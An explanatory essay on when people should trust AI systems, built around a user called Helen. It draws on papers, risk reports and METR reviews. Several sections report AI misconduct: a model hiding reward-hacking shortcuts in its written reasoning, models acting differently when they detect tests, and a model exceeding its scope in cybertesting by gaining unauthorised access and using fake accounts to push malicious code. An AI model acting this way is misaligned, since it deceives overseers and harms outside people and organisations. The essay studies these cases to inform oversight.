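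Missing steps are hard to notice partly because there is nothing on the page to point to. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, and an invented detail by checking the original material. To find a missing step, she has to work out what the argument needed and then see that it isn't there.

Ordinary arguments also leave out premises, and readers are used to supplying them. Logicians call such an argument an *enthymeme*. If the chatbot writes that the remedy is safe because its painkiller is harmless, Helen may unknowingly supply the false premise that nothing else in the remedy matters. Park and colleagues suggest that their participants accepted some incomplete reasoning in this way. They also acknowledge that some of the steps they removed may have been too obvious to mention. Participants who accepted reasoning without those steps did nothing wrong, so the figure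 of 61% probably overstates how badly people do.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which could be an excellent source of undercutting defeaters. If a chatbot wrote that it could not find the remedy's ingredients and would guess them, Helen could see the problem without knowing any medicine. But training can change what a model writes about its methods without improving the methods.

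*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is earning a good score without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes its tests only because it contains the expected answers.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that features of the model's solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that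 the penalty caused the change.

Suppose the model took shortcuts in 100 of every 1,000 solutions at the start, and that this number rose by the same 26%, to 126.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts that it leaves unmentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Solutions without a shortcut | 900 | 874 |

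Someone who counted only the mentions would conclude that shortcuts were becoming rarer. If the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, the chance that it took a shortcut in a solution that doesn't mention one rises from about 1.2% to 5%. A mention would still be a strong undercutting defeater, but the absence of one would be much weaker evidence that the solution was sound. A user who saw only the reasoning couldn't tell that this had changed.

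This was one small run that was not part of any model Google released, so the figures may be quite different elsewhere. Google presents the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy removes one cause of unmentioned shortcuts, but the model already left about one in nine unmentioned before the penalty had much effect. Written reasoning can also mislead without any such penalty, as Arcuschin and colleagues found when models argued for incompatible answers to the same question.

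### What designers can supply

Designers have the most influence over users' access to evidence. They can put evidence where a user is already reading, name its source and mark the sentence that supports the answer. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that designers should be careful about adding explanations, since people may then agree with answers more often and ask fewer questions.

Designers can also have a second AI model look for errors. Park and colleagues gave the flawed moral reasoning to six models. Each model found between 70% and 94% of the contradictions but only between 30% and 68% of the missing steps. In a smaller test with five attempts at each item, the checker identified every contradiction every time but still found only 42% of the missing steps across all five attempts.

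The wording of the request made a large difference. A checker found 31% of the missing steps when asked a general question about errors, and 79% when the request described the types of error. In both cases it wrongly reported a problem in 20% of sound reasoning. When asked specifically about missing steps, it found 90% of them but wrongly reported a problem in half of the sound reasoning.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers have a missing step. The request that describes the types of error would flag 79 of these, along with 180 sound answers. The more specific request would flag 90, along with 450 sound answers, so it would catch 11 more missing steps but raise 270 more false alarms. A user who kept meeting false alarms might reasonably start to ignore all the warnings, including the correct ones.

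Park and colleagues suggest that a user's disagreement with a verdict could prompt a closer look at the reasoning, though they have not tested this. This check would probably catch some errors that users now miss. But it would not happen when a user agrees with a badly reasoned verdict, and such a user is already less inclined to look for the flaw.

Making evidence easy to read also has a drawback. In early trials, before Warren and colleagues set a time limit, people often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI system. Reading the documents is a safe way to judge a claim, but a person who reads all the evidence each time has little use for the AI's verdict.

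Whatever the layout, Helen may open the right page and not realise that the decongestant it mentions is in her remedy under another name. The chatbot might also give her a consistent, well-explained wrong answer, repeat it when she asks again, and link to a reputable page that contains the same mistake. Nothing in or around that answer would defeat it, though she might still hesitate if she knew that the chatbot often made mistakes about medicines.

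## Knowing which subjects an AI system can be trusted on

If Helen knows that a chatbot often makes mistakes about medicines, she has a domain-level defeater, but she can know this only if she knows the boundaries of the chatbot's weak subjects.

### Where a domain ends

Here, a *domain* is a group of questions similar enough that a system's record on some of them is good evidence about the rest. Questions about medicines may form several domains rather than one, because a chatbot could be excellent on doses but poor on how medicines interact.

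People are fairly good at guessing which subjects someone else can be trusted on, because human abilities go together in familiar ways. A pharmacist who can explain an interaction between two medicines can surely read a label. AI abilities go together less predictably. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "jagged frontier", where AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard. Its examples include systems that speak dozens of languages but miscount the letters in a common word. Developers often fix failures like this one, but users can't infer from the fix where the next failure will be.

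An AI system's reliability doesn't always vary by subject. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists research in which larger models did worse on certain tests, longer reasoning lowered accuracy, and performance collapsed as problems became more complex. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces some failures to an intermediate step. A neural network had to predict features of the next board in a series, which required sums from the current board and information carried over from earlier ones. It learned some sums better than others, which explained part of the unevenness in its predictions. That was a small artificial task, but if chatbots fail in a similar way, one might handle tax law well except when a question requires counting days, which few users would think of as a separate subject.

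The way an answer is written gives little help either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a plausible, confident, wrong answer to a similar-looking one.

### Which record of success counts

Suppose Helen inherits a flat and asks a chatbot whether she owes local tax on it while it is empty. The company behind the chatbot reports that it correctly answered 94.2% of 1,000 legal questions.

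| Questions | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Local tax | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% |

The company's figure is true, but it would badly mislead Helen, because the chatbot is 20 times as likely to be wrong about local tax as about general law.

Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*. Helen's question belongs to many classes, including legal questions, local tax questions and questions about inheritance, and the chatbot's success rate may differ in each. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui 2013) cites Hans Reichenbach's rule of using the narrowest class with adequate statistics. Under this rule, Helen should use the 60% figure.

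The problem complicates the view that proven reliability is enough. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) explains that, for a reliabilist, the probability of forming a true belief from a model's output equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". Somebody has to decide which situations are relevant. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that comparing doctors with an AI system may give different results for the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these groups.

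Reichenbach's rule does not always make clear which class to use. Suppose only five of the 100 tax questions concerned empty property, and the chatbot got four right. That is 80%, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The 60% for local tax as a whole is much more precise, with a plausible range of about 50% to 69%. Classes can also overlap. If the chatbot is right about 97% of inheritance questions and 60% of local tax questions, and nobody has tested questions that are both, there is no narrowest class to use. Helen would be wise to assume the lower figure if a mistake would be expensive.

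Without restrictions, the rule also allows absurd classes. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* argues that one can almost always find a narrower class that gives an intuitively wrong answer. For example, one such class contains Helen's question and the 40 tax questions that the chatbot got wrong. This class is narrower than local tax, and the chatbot got every question in it that testers have marked wrong. Henry Kyburg and John Pollock proposed restrictions to exclude such classes, but the paper finds these restrictions inadequate. Requiring that people can identify the members of a class without knowing which answers were right would help, but Helen would still face the conflict between inheritance and local tax.

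In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe a prototype that compares a user's trust in a chatbot with an estimate of how trustworthy the chatbot is. They ran it for fifteen sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. One of the faults they report is that the estimate started from a global benchmark instead of evidence relevant to the task.

### Why averages can understate the risk

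Gans offers a theoretical model of how averages mislead. Questions lie along a line, and the AI system knows the right answers at scattered points. Between two known points, *a* and *b*, it estimates. The expected squared error at a question *x* is

σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

which is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them.

Gans compares the line to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so a person crossing it is on a span that averages 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Likewise, a test that gives every gap in a system's knowledge equal weight understates how often users encounter a large one. Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones would still make up 80% of the bridge. In the model, a system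 can similarly improve greatly and remain just as uneven.

Gans's model assumes that users' questions are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about subjects with plenty of training material, they will meet the large gaps less often than the model predicts. Helen's question about one town's tax on empty flats is probably not about such a subject.

Gans also shows why it is valuable to know where the gaps are. Suppose a user gains one unit from a right legal answer and loses 20 from a wrong one. Using the chatbot for all 1,000 questions would lose 218 units (942 − 58 × 20), so a user who can't tell the two kinds of question apart should not use it. Being able to tell them apart lets a user ask it only about general law, which gains 522 units (882 − 18 × 20).

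### Who can learn of a domain-level defeater

Different people are in a position to learn of different defeaters.

| Defeater | Example | Who is likely to learn of it first |
|---|---|---|
| Cases unlike the training data | Helen's town taxes empty flats in an unusual way | Local specialists, or developers who check their data |
| A changed rule or fact | The council doubles the charge in April | The council and its taxpayers |
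| A known cluster of errors | The chatbot confuses two towns with the same name | Testers, or users who compare notes |
| An unrepresentative test | Only a tenth of the questions concerned local tax | Anyone who can see the test questions |
| A new model version | The company replaces the version that it tested | The company |

These are mainly undercutting defeaters, although the council's new price list could also rebut an answer.

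*Dataset shift* is a mismatch between a system's training data and the data it processes in use. Hatherley's examples of causes include a hospital installing new record-keeping software, wealthier people moving into the area, and a celebrity's diagnosis bringing in many more patients worried about a rare disease. The hospital staff would notice the new patients, but perhaps only the developer knows that the training data contained few people like them. The defeater consists of both facts, so neither the staff nor the developer can respond to it properly without learning what the other knows.

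Everyone involved can miss a rule change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model then presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed. Helen's chatbot could likewise present last year's page from the council's own website as current. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that systems put a date on whatever they retrieve. A date would let Helen notice the defeater, provided she knows that the rules change each April.

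A test can be accurate and still not represent a particular user's questions. The chatbot that scored 94.2% would be right only 79% of the time for a landlord who asks about local tax half the time.

An AI system's record may no longer count after an update. In Loui's example, last year's record for the Mets doesn't matter if the baseball team is different this year. This is too strict for most AI updates, since a new version may behave much like the old one, but Hatherley warns that even minor updates can have dramatic effects. If two hospitals update their copies of a system separately, the copies may also start to give different outputs, so what a doctor learned about the system at one hospital may not hold at the other.

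Hatherley discusses the *compatibility score*, which measures how well an update preserves what users have learned about a system. It is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose an update raises the chatbot's score on the 100 tax questions from 60 to 70, but the new version gets only 45 of the original 60 right, for a compatibility score of 0.75. A user who had learned exactly which tax questions the old version could answer would now be misled on 15 of them. Developers could announce such changes after every update, but Hatherley notes that they often neglect to revise their documentation, and that general figures may not help with a specific decision.

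### Whether people carry trust from one task to another

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In it, 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about questions on pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

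Participants carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. At that rate, someone who finished the picture questions 90% confident would begin the next task about 18 points more confident than someone who finished the grammar task 30% confident. The 3-point estimate allows for some people being more optimistic than others throughout, and without that adjustment it rises to about 4 points.

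Biswas and colleagues treat judging an AI system afresh on each task as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because a system's failure at one task is some evidence about how well its makers built it. Carrying trust from one task to another is a mistake when people do it as readily between unrelated tasks as between similar ones. The experiment included no pair of similar tasks, so it can't show whether people do this.

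Older research suggests that people generalise too freely. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing an AI's answers to some questions and judging where else it would succeed. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to use them for. The models they tested are now old, but a better model can still lead people to use it for harder questions, where it makes its errors.

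In one small study, trust did vary from task to task. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an AI agent, a system that can act on a computer, for five tasks. The students trusted it least when it drafted and sent an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5), and they strongly wanted it to ask for approval first (4.65). They seem to have been cautious because nobody can unsend an email, rather than because of any sign that the agent wrote emails badly. Someone can guard against irreversible actions without knowing which subjects the agent is bad at.

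### After an error

Biswas and colleagues compared participants' estimates with a Bayesian benchmark. Suppose a user starts with confidence *p*, held as firmly as if she had already seen *S* answers. After *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones, her confidence should be

(*Sp* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

If Helen is 90% confident in the chatbot's tax answers and *S* = 10, one error should lower her confidence to about 82%. Participants adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. At that rate, Helen's confidence would fall only to about 86%.

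In a later reanalysis, the same researchers found that this average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that 67.3% of estimates did not change at all after feedback, while the rest changed at close to the benchmark rate. That rate partly reflects the selection of only those estimates that changed, and some participants may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to enter a new estimate. But the larger the gap between what participants expected and what happened, the more likely they were to change their estimate. A user who responds only to big surprises may ignore a series of small ones that together amount to a defeater.

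Errors on easy tasks might reduce trust more than errors on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed that people treat an AI's failure at a task humans find easy as strong evidence of how well it performs overall. Anthis and colleagues tested a related prediction with 577 people, who watched an AI tool fail at one, three or five of ten diagrams. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

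Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd boundary between what a system can and can't do if they can see it clearly. For example, people know when to use a calculator, even though it is excellent at arithmetic and useless for conversation. In the experiment, both patterns of error were about equally easy to notice. Helen's chatbot has no such visible pattern, so the result may not apply to her.

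### How reliance outgrows its warrant

Calibration debt is the idea that satisfactory use raises people's reliance on a system faster than the evidence for relying on it grows. So far, it is mostly a proposal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* illustrates it with a schematic graph, not measurements. Biswas and colleagues found slow updating, which, if anything, suggests that people learn too little from successes as well as from failures.

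In three experiments reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed the output of a system whose accuracy never changed. Participants came to think that a system that classified texts was getting more accurate, and that one that found objects in pictures was getting less accurate. This is some direct evidence that experience with a system can raise or lower people's trust in it without good reason.

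For a general chatbot, the greater danger may be that good experience on one subject makes people rely on it more for another. Suppose a tenth of Helen's legal questions concern local tax, the chatbot gets 40% of those wrong, and she eventually discovers one in five of the wrong answers. She will then discover a mistake about local tax only once in every 125 questions (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.008). Over those 125 questions, the chatbot will also give her about 118 right answers, nearly all of them about general law. If she carries even a third of the resulting confidence over to tax, one discovered error will do little to correct it. People at home probably learn where a chatbot is weak even more slowly than participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, who saw the correct answer after every round.

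Using AI more may not teach people which subjects to trust it on. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found no evidence that experienced users predicted an AI's choices better than others did, though predicting choices is different from predicting errors. A survey of university students, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), found that frequent users trusted the chatbot more, while those with deeper technical understanding were more cautious. The survey can't show whether frequent use caused the higher trust or resulted from it.

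### Licences, domain tests and stated limits

Human specialists show the limits of their expertise in several ways. A lawyer advertises a specialism, and if Helen asks about something else, the lawyer may send her to a colleague, partly to avoid being liable for bad advice. The lawyer's licence is a less specific guide, since in many countries it allows her to advise on most branches of law, but it does show that she passed exams. An exam tests only a small part of a subject, but examiners know roughly what else a person who passes is likely to have learned. They can't assume the same about a chatbot that passes. Its result is good evidence of how it would do on similar questions, but weaker evidence about the rest of the subject. Goldman recommends that novices look at credentials, but exam results are weaker credentials for chatbots than for people.

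Hatherley adds that a human expert can explain why she now gives different advice in the same circumstances. People do not always give such explanations. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, guidance on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful.

Published tests for each domain are the closest substitute for a specialism. Biswas and colleagues propose showing users reliability indicators for the task at hand, though they did not test any. Such an indicator could have shown Helen the 60%. Making the domains narrow enough takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that a chatbot is wrong less than 5% of the time on a subject, testers need to see it answer about 59 questions without a mistake. If 500 towns have their own tax rules, testing all of them takes about 29,500 questions. A chatbot can answer these in an afternoon, but someone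 has to work out the correct answers, and do it again when the rules change.

Companies can also state what a system is not for. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls for specifying intended and unintended uses, and for evaluators to explain how users should and should not interpret test results. It concedes that nobody can foresee every reliability problem in a general-purpose system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces many reliability risks to the difficulty of predicting how systems will behave. A stated limit is useful if it is specific. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes applies equally to general law and local tax, so it gives Helen no reason to treat them differently. A company could also declare every serious subject out of bounds to avoid blame, but users would soon learn to ignore the list.

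Users don't need to read such a list if the chatbot refuses questions outside its scope. Suppose it refuses 80 of the 100 local tax questions, and wrongly refuses 45 of the 900 general ones. Its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 5.8% to about 2.9%. Users avoid 33 wrong answers but lose about 92 right ones, which is worthwhile only if mistakes are serious or another source is easily available.

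The 20 tax questions that the chatbot still answers create a new danger. If it is no better at these than at the ones it refuses, it gets eight of them wrong. Helen knows that it usually declines questions it can't handle, so she would reasonably take an answer as a sign that it can handle the question.

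## When to stop trusting the system as a whole

Whether a chatbot declines a question about local tax depends on how its company trained it. The company could also have trained it to steer Helen toward businesses that pay the company. Her trust in the system covers the model, the people who build and run it, and the arrangements for checking them, so a system-level defeater can concern any of these.

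*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that such trust requires both competence and alignment, from the assistant and from its developer. The assistant must be able to do its job and must serve the user's values and interests. The developer must know how to build such an assistant and must want to. In one of the paper's examples, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, but its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. This assistant may be perfectly competent. Its bookings go through, and she may enjoy every holiday without learning that she could have had a better one for less.

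### What counts against a whole system

Payments from hotels give the developer a *conflict of interest*, a reason to want something other than what serves the user. Helen knew before she used the system that every company wants to make money, so that should hardly change her trust. Learning of a particular deal she hadn't known about should change it more.

Companies also offer evidence of good motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and listed things the company had done for safety at a commercial cost, such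 as supporting a Californian AI law when regulation was unpopular. A company that cared only about profit would be less likely to accept such costs. Mowshowitz thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several of these cases. Where they did, the action is weaker evidence of good motives, since a company with worse motives might have done the same.

A second kind of defeater is a *hidden objective*, an aim that a model pursues without its developer's knowledge. Unlike a slant toward sponsors, which the company chose, a hidden objective could surprise the company as much as Helen. The August 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. A model with context-dependent misalignment could answer Helen well for years because her questions never created the circumstances in which it behaves badly.

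Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. For example, a model might overstep its instructions in 20% of real tasks but never when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of tests, testers will see it overstep in only 2% of tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in March that awareness of being tested may have weakened Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

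The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, met a related problem when it tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test. Good behaviour in the test is consistent with both explanations, just as 1,000 correct verdicts were consistent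 with both scan-reading systems.

Oversight can fail too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across them in August while collecting material to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

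*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document, mentions a longer lapse, an eleven-month gap in a classifier used in the defences against chemical and biological weapons. A classifier is a program that sorts material automatically. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time.

Helen should be careful how she responds to admissions like these. They show that oversight failed, but also that somebody eventually looked and published what they found. A company that reports no failures may have had none, or it may never have looked. If users leave every company that admits a mistake for one that has admitted none, they may end up with worse oversight, and they will give companies a reason to keep quiet.

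### How a defeater moves between levels

Suppose Helen asks her assistant for a hotel, and it recommends one that costs £60 more than the hotel next door and has worse reviews. Until now, she thought there was a 2% chance that the system was slanted toward a sponsor. She estimates that a slanted system would give such an answer 30% of the time, and that an unslanted one would do so 1% of the time by mistake. Let S be the hypothesis that the system is slanted and A the answer she received. Then

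Pr(S | A) = (0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.38

A single answer has raised the chance of a system-level fault from 2% to about 38%.

If the assistant had instead added up the price of three nights wrongly, the chance that it was slanted would have stayed at 2%, provided that slanted and unslanted systems make such mistakes equally often. The mistake would defeat her trust in the total and might make her doubt the assistant's arithmetic. It would be evidence of a slant only if a slanted system were more likely to make it, for example because its mistakes tended to make the sponsor's hotel look cheaper.

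Doubt about the system also applies to answers Helen has not yet received. Before the odd recommendation, the chance that her next hotel recommendation would be similarly bad was about 1.6%. Now it is about 12% (0.38 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.01). If a bad recommendation costs her £60, her expected loss has risen from about 95p to about £7.20, which is more than the £5 worth of effort the assistant saves her each time. She should stop using it to choose hotels unless she also compares prices herself. She can still ask it about train times if nobody has a reason to pay to influence those answers.

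Good recommendations would restore her trust slowly. An unslanted system gives a good recommendation 99% of the time and a slanted one does so 70% of the time, so it would take about ten good ones in a row to bring the chance that the system is slanted back to 2%. Correct train times would not help, because a slanted system would get those right too.

Helen's estimates are the weak point in this calculation. If unslanted systems recommend strange hotels 10% of the time, the same answer should raise the chance of a slant only to about 6%. She can't reliably learn the real rate from her own few bookings.

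A hidden objective would give her reason to distrust more of the system's answers than a sponsor's slant would, because she could not tell which subjects it affected. If investigators found good evidence of one, she would have reason to stop relying on the system wherever she could not check its answers. She could still use it for the maze in Fok's example, where she can check the route by following it.

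### Letting other people look for defeaters

Testers could send the assistant 1,000 hotel requests and measure how often it favours a sponsor. Helen can't reasonably do that, and she can't read the developer's contracts or examine how it trained the model. But she can rely on people who do these things. In *delegated sensitivity*, other people look for defeaters and users respond to what they find. Some reliabilists similarly want institutions to certify systems for users, but a certificate helps with later defeaters only if somebody keeps looking for them and would withdraw the certificate if they found one.

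Delegated sensitivity works only if someone finds the defeater and publishes it, the news reaches Helen, and she responds. If investigators would find 80% of serious faults and publish 90% of those, and if Helen would hear of half of the published ones and act on 90% of those, she would respond to only about 32% of serious faults. Getting the news to her is probably the easiest step to improve. A company could, for instance, display an auditor's warning inside the chat window.

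She can use the same figures to work out how much hearing nothing should reassure her. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has a serious fault. If it has one, there is a 36% chance that she would have heard about it (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5), so hearing nothing should lower her estimate from 10% to about 6.6%. If the company could block bad news, so that investigators would publish only 30% of the faults they found, hearing nothing should lower it only to about 8.9%. If nobody is investigating, her estimate should stay at 10%.

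Manzini and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence to help users judge whether their trust is justified. The first concerns the *design* of the assistant. Developers should research how to make it safe and aligned, evaluate it throughout development and monitor it after release. They should also study how its features affect users. A friendly manner may help a child work with an AI tutor, for example, but it could also make an adult think a medical chatbot has a doctor's commitment to her health.

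The second kind concerns *organisational practices*, the steps a developer takes to show that it deserves trust. Manzini and colleagues think that evidence about design is not enough, because large models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every situation in which people will use them. For example, two assistants that each work well alone might cause trouble when they compete for the same concert tickets on behalf of different users. Users then have to depend on how the developer responds to problems its tests missed.

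*Third-party governance* provides the third kind, through rules and regulators that allow outside bodies to act as "custodians of public trust".

Each kind of check can reveal defeaters that the others miss. Tests of an assistant may show that it favours certain hotels, but they won't reveal the contract that explains why. A regulator might find the contract but would be unlikely to discover a hidden objective by reading company documents. Manzini and colleagues want measures at all three levels, and they acknowledge that documents describing the measures can only signal trustworthiness, not prove it. Their standards would apply to their own employer, since all six worked for Google or its laboratory Google DeepMind.

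They also distinguish trust from *confidence*. A patient may know nothing about the motives of a hospital's staff and still rely on them because of professional norms, certificates and laws. Delegated sensitivity gives Helen something closer to confidence. She doesn't need to judge the developer's character if she has good reason to think others would expose its failures.

### How a safety case records doubts

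Outside investigators need something definite to investigate. In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers often write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) produced templates for such arguments for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They designed the templates with autonomous vehicles and similar systems in mind, but Helen's booking assistant can illustrate the method.

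1. The developer states a claim: the assistant does not favour hotels that pay.
2. That is too vague to test, so the developer makes it precise. If a hotel starts or stops paying and nothing else changes, the assistant's recommendation will change in fewer than 1% of requests.
3. The developer divides the claim into smaller ones about the parts of the system. One concerns the model, another the standing instructions that the company gives it, and a third the search tool that supplies the list of hotels.
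4. The developer attaches evidence to each. For example, testers run 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in which hotel pays, and no recommendation changes. They can then be 95% confident that the true rate for requests of this kind is below about 0.3%.
5. The developer adds a *side claim* that explains why the evidence supports the claim, such as that the test requests resemble those of real users.
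6. The developer and outside reviewers look for defeaters, record them in the case, and change the case until it answers them.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the same distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters that epistemologists use. Defeaters for the assistant's case might look like this.

| Defeater | Type | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' records show the assistant switching to a hotel soon after it began to pay | Rebutting | Investigate, then repair the assistant or give up the claim |
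| The model may have recognised the test | Undercutting | Repeat the test with requests copied from real conversations |
| Testers tried only large cities | Undercutting | Test small towns, or limit the claim to cities |
| The company has updated the model since the test | Undercutting | Run the test again |

One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops where officials and outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

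Once the developer has recorded a defeater, people know in advance what would count against the claim. When the company announces an update, anyone with the table can see that the test results no longer support the claim about the current model. This helps Helen even if she never sees the table, as long as somebody who does would warn her.

Safety cases leave out doubts nobody thought of. It is also hard to say how much confidence should remain after the developer has answered the recorded doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues describe methods of calculating this as "very much a research topic". In many situations, they say, people simply judge that a defeater is no longer a significant source of doubt. A developer that makes this judgement about its own product again has a conflict of interest.

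### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report contains an argument that resembles a safety case. The company makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings and divides several of them into smaller claims. Among other things, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

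The company also lists limitations that are undercutting defeaters for its own argument, such as that models may notice tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. It includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude's approval would be weak evidence about hidden objectives, since a model that had them might approve as readily as one that didn't.

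Readers can interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" quite differently. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 2% chance of unnoticed misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that safeguards would contain it. That leaves a 0.8% chance of misalignment that safeguards would not contain. Another reader might reasonably take "very unlikely" to mean 8%, which gives 3.2% with the same 60% estimate for safeguards. These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic gives its claims in words.

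In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

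In Pollock's terms, METR undercut much of Anthropic's argument without rebutting its conclusion, then accepted the conclusion largely for a different reason. METR (2026) had done something similar in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. The company had, for example, mistakenly counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

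Users could easily infer too much from the October review. Helen wants to know whether a cold remedy is safe with her tablets, and an AI with a low risk of causing a catastrophe could still make frequent mistakes about medicines. The review gives her no reason either to stop asking Claude ordinary questions or to think its answers are accurate. The review matters more to a business deciding whether to let Claude run its computer systems unsupervised.

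That business should also notice why METR thought the risk was low. A model may be safe because it would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, or because it lacks the ability. If it is safe only because it lacks the ability, the release of a more capable model undercuts the assessment, even if the company trained both in the same way. The assessment may not last long, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

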